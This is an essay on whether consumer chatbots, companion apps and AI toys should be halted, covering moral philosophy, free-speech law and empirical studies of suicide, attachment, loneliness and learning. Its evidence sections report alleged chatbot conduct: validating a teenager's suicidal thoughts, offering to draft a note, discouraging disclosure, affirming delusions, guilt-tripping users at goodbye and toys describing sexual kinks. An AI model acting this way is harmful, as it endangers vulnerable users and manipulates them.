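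Bertram doubted that most people would agree. A reader of his post suggested that people who do agree may be responding to the fact that Jones needs rescuing from harm while the viewers only miss a pleasure, rather than to the numbers. In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating defends such a priority, arguing that serious injuries matter more than most benefits because they take away a person's ability to lead a normal life.

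Scanlon originally drew a general rule from such cases, that we should compare one person's objection only with the strongest objection of any other single person. Applied to outcomes, this rule would require removing the invented chatbot from sale, because no user's six minutes compares with a death, and it would also require removing private cars.

Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, calls the rule a mistake. He now thinks that reasons add up, but only if they are relevant to the decision. Relevance, in his view, depends on people's relations to one another as well as on how much each could lose. A television company owes its viewers the match it promised them, so it should schedule maintenance for when few people are watching. But the promise no longer binds the company when a technician is in agony, and the viewers then have no claims to add up, however many of them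 there are.

On this view, a company that knew a feature was driving a particular user towards suicide could not justify leaving it running on the grounds that millions of others enjoyed it. Halting the whole product is different, because some of the other users have much weightier interests at stake than watching a football match. Some people rely on a chatbot for company or to understand a diagnosis, and it is hard to see why those interests would be irrelevant. Scanlon admits he has no general account of relevance and knows of no satisfactory account of when many small burdens outweigh a few great ones.

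*Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots* (Liao and Lim, 2024) discusses *limited aggregation*, a family of compromises under which claims add up in some cases but not others, depending on their strength. Critics, including Norcross, object that such views violate basic principles of rational choice.

### Harms too small to notice

In the reverse case, a companion chatbot makes ten million people very slightly lonelier and gives a few thousand isolated people company they badly need. The change in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues measured may be too small for any one person to notice.

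Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that ignoring unnoticeable effects is a mistake. He imagines a thousand wounded men lying thirsty in a desert, and a thousand people who can each pour a pint of water into a cart. The men will share the water equally, so each pint gives every man a thousandth of a pint. Once a hundred people have contributed, no man could notice the difference from one more pint. If unnoticeable effects didn't matter, the other nine hundred people would have no reason to contribute, yet together they would relieve a great deal of pain.

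Parfit argues that pain can lessen by an amount too small to notice. If it could not, a man's pain would be at least as bad after the 101st pint as after the 100th, at least as bad after the 102nd as after the 101st, and so on up to the 1,000th. A full pint would then relieve his thirst no better than a tenth of a pint, which is absurd.

Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed with Parfit that people should not ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of people, but found his three main arguments highly questionable. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit withdrew the part of his explanation that said people must sometimes consider the effects of what a group does together. He now thought they never need to.

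Even if Parfit's conclusion is right, his example gives critics of chatbots only limited support. The drops of water all go to the same thousand men, so each man's relief eventually becomes obvious. But if ten million people each become imperceptibly lonelier, there may be no one who becomes very lonely as a result.

A closer parallel is Parfit's case of the harmless torturers, which the New Statesman recounts. A thousand torturers each increase every victim's pain imperceptibly, and the victims end up in agony. Something similar could happen to a teenager who uses a companion chatbot, an AI tutor and an endless video feed, each of which replaces a little human contact. Each company could truthfully say that its own product made no noticeable difference.

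Scanlon's revised view also limits what slight harms can justify. A user who has become slightly lonelier can object only to her own loss. The losses of millions of others do not combine with hers into one large objection, because nobody suffers them all. They can at most reduce the burden of accepting her objection, and only if such a slight loss is relevant when preventing it would take away an isolated person's main company. Norcross would let enough slight losses outweigh the isolated users' gains. Both views could support a remedy that burdens nobody much, such as a reminder to take a break after an hour.

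### Risks that nobody agreed to

We know that Jones is the person in pain, but a legislature deciding about a chatbot doesn't know whom the chatbot will harm. This matters for *contractualism*, Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. Contractualists have to decide whether a person's objection should be based on the harm she eventually suffers or on the small chance of it beforehand.

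In *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick argues that people's objections to a policy should depend on the chances it gives them beforehand. Rüger describes Frick's main example in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018). A virus will kill a million children unless the government produces a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death, so about a thousand would die. If objections depend on how each child ends up, the government should choose the paralysing vaccine, because losing the use of a leg is not nearly as bad as dying. Frick prefers the riskier one. Someone thinking only of any single child's interests would choose it, so the government can justify the choice to every child without adding up benefits across them.

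This reasoning could justify leaving a general chatbot on sale. If the benefit to each user outweighs a one-in-a-million risk of grave harm, the product is in everyone's interest beforehand, including that of the person it later harms. But the argument holds only if the benefit outweighs the risk for every user, and some users are probably at much greater risk because they are already unwell. Frick rejects a third vaccine that would certainly fail for a thousand children whom doctors can identify in advance. Nobody could tell those children that it was in their interest. A company is in a similar position if it can tell from users' messages which of them are in danger, and it owes those users more protection than it owes the average user.

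Rüger objects that Frick's view makes too much depend on ignorance. He imagines that a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. A bystander must choose whether the villain shoots at one weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, disfiguring their occupants. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 10, disfigurement reduces a person's well-being to 9.5. If everyone can see who is in the weak box, contractualists agree that the bystander should spare that person. If opaque glass hides who is in it, each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.6 if the villain shoots at the weak box and about 9.5 if he shoots at the others, so on Frick's view the bystander should let him shoot at the weak box. Rüger sees no reason why opaque glass should make that difference, and his objection seems right.

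The worry with chatbots is that a company could improve its moral position by not finding out which users are vulnerable. Frick partly answers this by excusing ignorance only when there are justifiable limits on what people can spend to remove it. A company whose software already processes every message can't easily claim that looking for signs of danger would cost too much.

Other philosophers doubt that contractualism is sufficient on its own. John (2014) finds in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* that judging risks beforehand fits many intuitions about public health but may not fit all of them. Bognar argues in *Trading off lives and livelihoods* against using contractualism to decide how far governments should restrict civil liberties in a health emergency.

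Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts instead from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people. Taken strictly, this right would make society impossible, because anyone could stop her neighbour from driving. Hansson therefore allows people to expose someone to a risk, but only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Requiring only that total benefits outweigh the risks could leave one person bearing all the risk for the benefit of others, while requiring each risk to benefit the person who bears it would be too strict.

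His proposal covers people who never use the product. A woman who doesn't use chatbots might have to put up with ruder colleagues but also get clearer letters from her doctor. She has no complaint if such exchanges leave her better off and with a fair share of the benefits. An AI toy is harder to defend on these terms, because the child bears the developmental risk while the parents get part of the benefit, such as a quiet half hour, and the company gets the profit.

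### Protecting adults from themselves

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, he wrote, "is not a sufficient warrant". Philosophers call this the harm principle, and interfering with someone for their own good *paternalism*. A law against drinking alone at home is paternalistic, but a law against drunk driving is not, because it protects other people.

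Mill knew that governments could get round the principle by restricting sellers instead of users. When campaigners in his day sought to ban the sale of alcohol, he replied that the state might as well forbid a man to drink wine as deliberately make it impossible for him to get any. He was even more hostile to their claim that drinkers violated everyone else's "social rights" by weakening society. He thought that a right to have everyone else behave as they ought would justify any restriction of liberty. An argument for halting chatbots because they make society lonelier or less thoughtful has to identify whom chatbot use harms and how, or it will rely on the same kind of right.

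But Mill did allow stopping a man from crossing an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. This supports intervention when users misunderstand what they have chosen. Harcourt, in *What Should We Do About Chatbots?*, suspects that many users do. He compares chatbots with pornography, which also takes one desire out of a human relationship and satisfies it separately. He argues that people who use pornography know they are not in a relationship, while many chatbot users seem not to. His main remedy is education, including asking young people whether a chatbot that talks for three hours is really being patient. If they understand the answer and still prefer the chatbot, the bridge example no longer supports stopping them.

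Scanlon gives another reason for leaving the choice to individuals. Suppose one person would reasonably give up the right to keep her own organs in exchange for a right to demand other people's when she needs them more, while another would reasonably refuse. The first person's reasons may justify her own choice without justifying imposing the same rule on everyone. Similarly, a woman may have good reasons to avoid companion chatbots while her neighbour has good reasons to use one, and a ban would prevent him from acting on them. Taggart Tech's *GenAI* (2026) draws much the same line, expressing a wish to "disinvent" generative AI because of its harms but opposing a legal ban.

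### The argument for banning cigarettes

The philosophical debate about cigarettes is the closest precedent for a paternalistic ban on a popular consumer product. Hansson cites evidence that smoking may shorten the lives of as many as half of smokers. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly argues that governments should ban cigarettes for smokers' own good. She thinks people predictably fail to pursue their own goals because they discount the future and assume that bad outcomes will happen to someone else. In her view, paternalistic coercion is justified if the activity conflicts with people's long-term aims, the law would work, its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, and no other measure would achieve the law's purpose more efficiently.

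Kalle Grill and Kristin Voigt reach a similar conclusion in *The case for banning cigarettes* (2016) but rely less on psychology. Lifelong smokers lose about ten years of life on average, and the harm falls disproportionately on disadvantaged people. Grill and Voigt accept that a ban would restrict freedom, fail to respect some smokers' autonomous choices and might make a few smokers worse off. They think the gains in well-being and equality outweigh all this, provided the ban is effective.

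Critics of Grill and Voigt object to treating a competent adult's decision as one more consideration that can be outweighed. The philosopher Jessica Flanigan argues that public health officials should respect people's choices for the same reasons that doctors should. A doctor may not force a life-saving operation on a competent patient who refuses it, even if the patient's reasons are poor. If that is right, it is hard to see why the state may take away a contented smoker's cigarettes. Critics also object that the argument could extend to alcohol, rich food and mountaineering. Grill and Voigt can answer that few other pleasures shorten life by a decade, but this answer also weakens the case for applying their argument to chatbots.

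Halting companion chatbots for adults meets Conly's conditions poorly. Many smokers want to quit, which suggests that smoking conflicts with their own aims. Some users of companion chatbots probably feel the same, but a widower who talks to one every evening may be doing exactly what he wants. Nobody has shown that the average user loses anything comparable to the ten years of life a smoker can lose. Ex-smokers can also get nicotine from patches or gum, whereas the widower may have no substitute for his chatbot. The argument from inequality is uncertain too, since the people most at risk may also be those who value the product most.

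### Freeing people from a trap

Product market traps are an argument for a halt even if users judge their own interests correctly. If a student uses an app only because her friends do, and would prefer that none of them used it, a law that removes it for everyone is not paternalistic, at least towards her, because it gives her an outcome she couldn't get alone.

In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill imagined that all factory workers would be better off if they cut the working day from ten hours to nine. If most agreed to do so voluntarily, each would gain by working the tenth hour for extra pay, and the agreement would collapse. Mill thought such workers might need a law to give effect to their judgment of their own interests, rather than to overrule it. He didn't commit himself to such a law in practice.

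Some people in any market, however, will want to keep the product, as many of the TikTok users on campus apparently did. A halt wouldn't be paternalistic towards them either, because its purpose is to help other people. But it would coerce them, and the harm principle allows coercion only to prevent harm to others. Being left out of a group chat, or having to compete with classmates who use AI, may not count as harm in this sense. Mill denied that people who lose a fair competition have any right to be protected from the disappointment.

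Majority support is not enough to justify a halt. Suppose that 70 of a product's 100 users would each gain $20 if it were halted, while the other 30 would each lose $50. A halt would win the vote but reduce total welfare by $100. If each of the 30 would lose only $40, a halt would raise total welfare by $200, but the minority would still lose $1,200. In principle, the majority could compensate them. If each of the 70 paid $18, each of the 30 would receive $42, and everyone would end up $2 better off.

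Governments rarely arrange such payments, partly because everyone would have a reason to exaggerate their losses. They can still reduce what the minority loses by halting no more than is needed to break the trap. If the problem is competition for marks, a ban on using AI for graded homework across all competing schools would leave adults free to use chatbots, and students free to use them for other things. A small gain for each member of the majority seems a poor reason to take away something vital to the minority, as chatbots might be to isolated users.

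### Children and others who cannot consent

Mill restricted his principle to adults. A small child cannot judge the risks of a companion chatbot and usually doesn't choose her own toys, so protecting her from a harmful one doesn't override a decision she was competent to make. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future", meaning that adults should not close off options the child may want when she grows up. If a toy impaired a child's ability to make friends, it would reduce her freedom later, so even someone who cares only about liberty has a reason to worry about it.

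Age limits are also fairer than they first appear. Banning cigarettes for adults would deprive a contented smoker of them for life, while a 13-year-old barred from using a companion chatbot has to wait only a few years. Everyone born after the rule takes effect faces the same restriction at the same age, and no group permanently gives something up for another.

The argument weakens as children get older. A 16-year-old can understand a good deal about chatbots, may have chosen one for sensible reasons and will soon have to manage without protection. *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, argues against age limits on companion chatbots. It cites a survey in which 72 percent of young people had tried one. Most saw them as tools, not friends, but many used them for advice, emotional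 support or practice in social skills. A ban would take away help that is available at any hour, including from teenagers who feel unable to talk to anyone they know.

ITIF also argues that excluding children burdens adults, because a company has to check the age of every user, and some methods require people to reveal their identity to a service with which they may discuss their health or sexuality. Lawmakers also find it hard to define a companion chatbot. ITIF argues that the wording of one bill in Congress, the CHAT Act, would have covered ChatGPT and even Apple's Siri. ITIF prefers better parental controls and more openness about what the chatbots discuss.

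These are good objections to badly drafted age limits. The privacy objection doesn't apply to SB 867, which doesn't require shops to check anyone's age. Parental controls are also an awkward remedy for some of the teenagers ITIF has in mind. ITIF praises companion chatbots as a "safe forum" for exploring parts of one's personality, but a boy who wants to ask whether he is gay may not feel safe doing so if his father can supervise his conversations.

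In *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, a set of responses in Issues in Science and Technology to an article on teenagers, the founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy takes the opposite view and calls for a federal prohibition on emotionally immersive chatbots for minors. He argues that their makers profit from dependence, and writes that society wouldn't let drug companies test unapproved drugs on teenagers. The comparison puts the burden of showing safety on the companies. But regulators approve some drugs for children after trials, and a permanent prohibition would give a safe chatbot no similar way to qualify.

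Three other contributors, from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and Law School, propose a middle option. At the start of each conversation, a young user would choose a role for the chatbot, such as tutor or companion, and the chatbot would have to keep to it. The companion role could then be unavailable below a certain age. Young users could still get help with calculus, and there would be less need to define which products are companions. However, the software would have to reliably keep a conversation about calculus from turning into one about loneliness.

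Age is an imperfect guide to whether someone can consent. Another contributor to the same collection discusses older people with dementia, who may not understand that they are talking to a machine. A minimum age doesn't protect them, and a maximum age would insult the many older people who do understand. People with dementia need safeguards that depend on their condition, such as the involvement of a guardian or carer.

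### Free speech and the case against banning chatbots

In the United States, opponents of a ban can also appeal to the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, does so as part of a wider case against banning chatbots. She argues that chatbots differ from cars because people use them to ask questions, look for information and express themselves, so a government that allowed only "beneficial" chatbots would have to decide which conversations are worth having. An exception for educational tools might let a student use a purpose-built tutor but not learn the same material from a general chatbot.

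Huddleston also emphasises what users would lose. Blind people use chatbots to describe their surroundings, and some autistic people use them to work out how to handle an argument with a friend. Thirty users of the companion chatbot Replika credited it with stopping them from attempting suicide. Huddleston concedes that these anecdotes prove little about chatbots in general, but many of the reports of harm are anecdotes too. There are also less restrictive measures than a halt, such as parental controls, better testing and requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is one.

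This argument is persuasive against banning general chatbots, but less so against narrow halts. An AI toy for a three-year-old doesn't help anyone research a medical condition, and adults lose few conversations under a law that leaves chatbots on other devices alone. A less restrictive measure is also an alternative only if it works, and a disclosure doesn't work for a toddler who can't understand it.

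A separate question is whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output at all, since a chatbot has no opinions that a court clearly has to respect. The strongest argument for protection relies on the users' right to receive information and ideas. A reader may lose as much when the state suppresses a useful text written by software as when it suppresses one written by a person. The company's choices about how the chatbot responds may also be a form of expression, like an editor's.

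A federal court in Florida considered these arguments in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the companion chatbot service Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's words were speech that its users had a right to receive. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed the company to rely on its users' rights but wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She let most of the claims proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

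The ruling gives only limited support for a halt. Conway did not decide that chatbot output lacks protection, and a decision by one trial judge doesn't bind other courts. Garcia was seeking compensation for a particular death, whereas a ban would stop all of a chatbot's conversations in advance, including the harmless ones. A court could reasonably allow a claim like Garcia's and still reject a ban.

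The Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) is a greater obstacle. The Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that video games are protected speech and that the state had not shown that violent ones harm children. Because the state bore the risk of uncertainty, the Court wrote, "ambiguous proof will not suffice". This standard is almost the reverse of the precautionary principle. If a court treats a chatbot toy like a violent video game, California will need evidence of harm that it doesn't yet have.

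*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided in June 2025, is a more helpful precedent for supporters of age limits. The Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check users' ages, even though the checks also burden adults. But the decision relied on states' existing power to keep sexually explicit material from minors, and most chatbot conversations are not sexually explicit.

A legislature is more likely to avoid *Brown* if it restricts how a product behaves instead of what it may talk about. California's video game law applied only to games with violent content, while SB 867 applies to toys that can sustain a relationship with a child, whatever they talk about. A manufacturer could reply that friendly conversation is itself speech, so a law against simulated friendship is a law against what the toy says. The reply has some force, particularly when the users are adults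 who want such conversations. When the user is three years old, the state can answer that it is regulating a product that encourages attachment, but this answer will be more convincing if someone can show that the attachment does harm.

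## What is known about harm from consumer AI products

A legislature that wants to halt a friendly chatbot has to decide how much evidence of harm is enough. It may restrict a safe product, which is a false alarm, or leave a harmful one on sale, which is a missed harm. If it demands stronger proof, it will raise fewer false alarms but miss more harms, and only better research reduces both errors.

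Scientists usually guard more against false alarms than against missed effects. By convention, they call a result significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time, but they often accept a 20 percent chance of missing a real effect of the size they are looking for. This suits science, because a researcher who isn't sure can say so and run another study, whereas a regulator who waits for another study in effect chooses to leave the product on sale.

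How sure the regulator should be depends on what each error costs. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a missed harm and *p* the chance that the product is harmful. Restriction has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and continued sale has an expected cost of *pM*, so restriction is better when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

For the invented chatbot toy, *F* is 10 and *M* is 40, which gives the 20 percent threshold. No scientist would report a harm as established if its probability were only 20 percent. If people already depended on the toy and *F*, the harm from a false alarm, were also 40, the threshold would rise to 50 percent. The same evidence can therefore justify keeping a new product off the market but not withdrawing one that people already depend on.

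### The Setzer and Raine cases

Much of the public evidence about chatbots and suicide comes from lawsuits. Sewell Setzer III, the 14-year-old whose mother sued Character.AI, had been talking to a chatbot that played a television character. In *SB827*, supporters of a Maryland bill summarise her allegations that the chatbot joined him in sexual role-play and urged him to "come home" to it when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

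Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, confided in ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, offered to draft a suicide note and discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might have noticed. They say it served as his "suicide coach", PolitiFact reports.

These are one side's claims, and the Setzer case settled before a court decided what had caused his death. But if the quoted messages are accurate, they show that a chatbot can answer a suicidal teenager in a way that no responsible adult would. They also show a plausible way a chatbot could contribute to a suicide, since a boy who hides his plans from his parents loses a chance of rescue. They can't show whether either boy would have lived without the chatbot.

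Reports of delusions have the same limits. Some people have developed psychotic symptoms, or become more ill, during long conversations in which a chatbot agreed with their delusions. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review for psychiatrists, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the reports cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. In one case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, including drugs, and not the main cause.

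Case reports show what can go wrong but are a poor guide to how often it does. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a review for Virginia's legislature by its Joint Commission on Technology and Science, notes that The New York Times documented more than 50 psychological crisis cases within a year. The commission found little evidence of cause and effect across the population. Applying a regulator's standard of evidence rather than a scientist's, it still recommended legislation because some of the harms are extreme and companies' voluntary efforts have not been enough.

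### Why a few deaths do not show a raised rate

In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that as many as 1,500 people a week might be discussing suicide with ChatGPT before killing themselves, according to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*. His figure was an estimate. He apparently started from about 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and assumed that a tenth of those people talked to ChatGPT, as Marketing Magazine's *How Many Suicides Because Of ChatGPT?* explains.

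If a tenth of the world uses ChatGPT, then about a tenth of the people who die by suicide will have used it, even if it contributed to none of their deaths. That is about 78,000 people a year. This figure is a baseline for comparison and doesn't measure how many deaths ChatGPT contributed to. News reports of fifty such deaths, or even five hundred, would not show that users die by suicide more often than other people.

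By the same arithmetic, a small number of lawsuits offers little reassurance. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1 percent, about 780 more people would die each year, and nobody could detect the increase from news reports.

To find out, researchers would have to compare death rates:

rate ratio = (deaths among users ÷ years of use) ÷ (deaths among similar non-users ÷ years observed).

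Suppose researchers follow ten million users and ten million similar non-users for a year, and 1,100 users and 1,000 non-users die by suicide. The rates are 11 and 10 per 100,000, a ratio of 1.1, and there are 100 excess deaths among users. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 46, so 100 is just large enough to be convincing. With one million people in each group, the deaths would be 110 and 100, and the difference of 10 would be smaller than the 14 or so that chance typically produces.

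The main difficulty is finding non-users who are similar to the users. Depressed people may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, in which case users would have a higher death rate than non-users even if the chatbot helped them. Researchers would need to know how ill people were before they started using it.

Even if the ratio were 1, a chatbot could be leading to some deaths. If it led to 50 suicides and prevented 50 others, the rate would not change.

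### Companies' own counts

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that in a given week about 0.15 percent of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, these percentages represent about 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people respectively.

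These alarming numbers mainly show that a very popular product has many distressed users. Platformer cites an estimate that about one in eight young American adults seriously considered suicide in 2024. That figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.15 percent, which covers only what people typed in a single week. The counts are also uncertain. OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small changes in measurement can greatly change the totals, and that its system has to flag some harmless conversations to catch enough of the dangerous ones.

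The chatbot's responses to these users are more informative. OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The version of GPT-5 released in October 2025 behaved as the company wanted in 91 percent of them, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI wrote the standard itself with advice from clinicians, who agreed with one another on whether a response was good only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

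In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used these figures to assess whether chatbots were becoming more dangerous. They estimated that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The number of such conversations therefore rose by about two thirds, but their share of the total fell from 60 percent to 33 percent.

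The totals are probably too high. Mengesha and colleagues took the share of bad responses from OpenAI's tests, which the company deliberately made difficult and says don't represent ordinary use. They also assumed that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. The direction of the trend is more reliable than the totals, but still far from certain. After allowing for errors in their estimates, they put a weight of 59 percent on falling risk per conversation and 10 percent on rising risk, with the rest inconclusive.

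A falling share of bad conversations suggests that a product is getting safer, but the harm a halt could prevent depends on their total number. News reports are a poor guide to either figure. After removing duplicates and general stories from a sample of the OECD's database of AI incidents, Mengesha and colleagues were left with one individual American case for 2024 and three for 2025.

### Attachment

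In randomised trials, researchers decide who uses which chatbot, which avoids the problem that troubled people may be more likely to seek chatbots out. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative trial so far. The researchers adjusted the internal signals of an open AI model to make five versions of a chatbot, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was very warm and actively encouraged a relationship. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

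At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But over the month, users of the warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and afterwards they were about 6 points more inclined to seek an AI companion. Attachment was highest with the moderately warm version and lower with the warmest.

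Kirk and colleagues were most concerned about people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. About 23 percent of participants showed this pattern. It was roughly 4 percentage points more common among people who used a warm version of the chatbot than among those who used a cold one. When the conversations were also about personal matters, the difference was about 9 points.

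This is good evidence that a chatbot's design affects attachment, but weaker evidence of dependence. Kirk and colleagues measured "wanting" by how sad people felt when a conversation ended, which does not show that they were unable to stop. Much of the increase also came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose access. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller study in which researchers checked on participants four weeks after a trial and found that word games had been more habit-forming than an AI companion.

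Some companies do try to make their products harder to leave. The same paper describes an audit of six major companion apps. Five of them used manipulative messages when users said goodbye, such as appeals to guilt or hints about what they would miss, and these messages increased engagement. A regulator could object to the messages without proving addiction, and could ban them without halting anything else.

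### Loneliness

There is only weak evidence that chatbots make people lonelier or that they cure loneliness. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm versions of a chatbot had no clear effect on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. People who used them did an estimated 0.04 standard deviations better than people who used cold versions, with a margin of error from 0.02 worse to 0.10 better. A large effect of warmth over four weeks, good or bad, is therefore unlikely. But everyone in the comparison used a chatbot, so it doesn't show how using one compares with using none.

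*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has a similar gap. The study assigned 981 participants to talk for four weeks with a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, on personal or other topics. None of these differences had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

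*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had a better comparison group but was much smaller. For three weeks, 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison would have had about an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, but only about a 10 percent chance of detecting one of 0.1. Zhao and colleagues measured an effect of about 0.1 when people stopped using AI for two weeks. The smaller trial is therefore evidence against a large harm, but it could easily have missed a small one.

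A chatbot's effects also depend on what people would otherwise be doing. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports a randomised study of 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. This suggests that a chatbot may do no harm when it replaces a journal, but may deprive its user of some relief from loneliness when it replaces a person, even a stranger.

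Trials lasting a few weeks can't show what happens over years, and longer studies without random assignment are harder to interpret. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they later felt more emotionally isolated, according to a single question. On a broader and more stable measure, there was evidence only for the reverse, that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. At least part of the link between chatbots and loneliness therefore seems to come from lonely people seeking company.

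There is also some evidence of benefit. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a study in which people who talked to the companion chatbot Replika started out about as lonely and socially anxious as a comparison group, but were less lonely and less anxious than that group after one, three and five months. A ban would remove this kind of benefit. However, the finding is hard to reconcile with the results for the Canadian students, and it would be unwise to rely on either study alone.

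Studies of ordinary users may also miss serious harm to a small minority. If a chatbot seriously harmed two of 2,000 representative adults, the average effect could still be close to zero. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that signs of dependence and withdrawal are correlated with mental health symptoms. This correlation can't show which came first, but it suggests that researchers should recruit people who are already unwell, with careful safeguards.

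### Learning

The experimental results here are mixed. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use any AI tool. All the students then took a test without AI, and about a week later took another test and wrote another essay, again without AI.

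On the first test, students without access to AI answered 56.3 percent of the questions correctly, and those with access scored 6.7 percentage points higher. A week later the gain was still 5.1 points. Both gains were about 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student past about a tenth of the class. The essays the AI group wrote a week later were also clearer and more relevant to the question.

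The results depended on how students used AI. About half of the AI users mainly asked it for explanations, and they kept most of their gains on the tests. About a third mainly had it do the work. Their first essays were much better than those of students without AI, but their second essays were no better. The students chose how to use AI, so some of this difference may reflect what kind of student has AI do the work.

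Cheating may account for part of the immediate gain, because students in the AI group were also more likely to break the rules on the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that it could explain up to about a third. A bigger limitation is that everyone spent about the same time studying. Outside a laboratory, many students use AI to finish sooner, and someone who learns 10 percent more per hour but studies for half as long learns less overall.

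Contractor and Reyes also compared their results with those of 13 other randomised experiments, and the average effect was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses tended to occur when AI could do the practice for the learner. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students with an ordinary chatbot solved more practice problems but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on a later exam without it. Strömberg and colleagues found that AI raised homework scores and lowered exam scores, with the losses concentrated among students who appeared to be outsourcing their work. However, Fischer and colleagues found that an AI tutor based on the course text raised exam results by 0.34 standard deviations.

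An experiment with real grades would be more convincing, but it is hard to run. Benedek and Sziklai (2025), in *Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes*, let a randomly chosen half of the students in a course at Corvinus University of Budapest use AI in classes and exams. They planned to compare the two groups on a short paper test without AI. After students complained to the media and eventually to the state secretary for higher education, the researchers had to merge the groups for the final exam, when the paper test was due. Benedek and Sziklai still conclude that uncontrolled use of AI leads to disengaged students with little understanding. Without the planned comparison, their conclusion is more an informed impression than a measured effect.

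They also took the students' reaction as a sign that AI had become indispensable to them. Perhaps it had, but students might also object to any exam in which only half the class was given a useful tool, even though the teachers adjusted the marks to compensate.

Together, the experiments give schools a reason to restrict AI that does the exercise for the student, which is also the kind of tool parents were more willing to ban. The experiments don't support a general claim that chatbots make students learn less.

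### AI toys

The evidence on AI toys comes mostly from adults trying to get harmful answers from them. In 2025 researchers at the U.S. Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, asked three toys where to find knives, how to light matches and what sexual kinks are. The toys usually changed the subject or suggested asking a grown-up, according to the Miami Herald's *San Diego legislator wants 4-year ban on AI toys*. But they sometimes answered. FoloToy's Kumma, a teddy bear that initially ran on OpenAI's technology, called kink "a fascinating topic" and described restraint and blindfolds.

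*California State Senate Passes Bill to Keep Kids Safe*, from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 867, says researchers also found features that encouraged more use and risks to children's privacy. But few three-year-olds ask about sexual topics such as kink, and a tester who repeatedly tries to get a bad answer from a toy will get one sooner than a child who wants a story.

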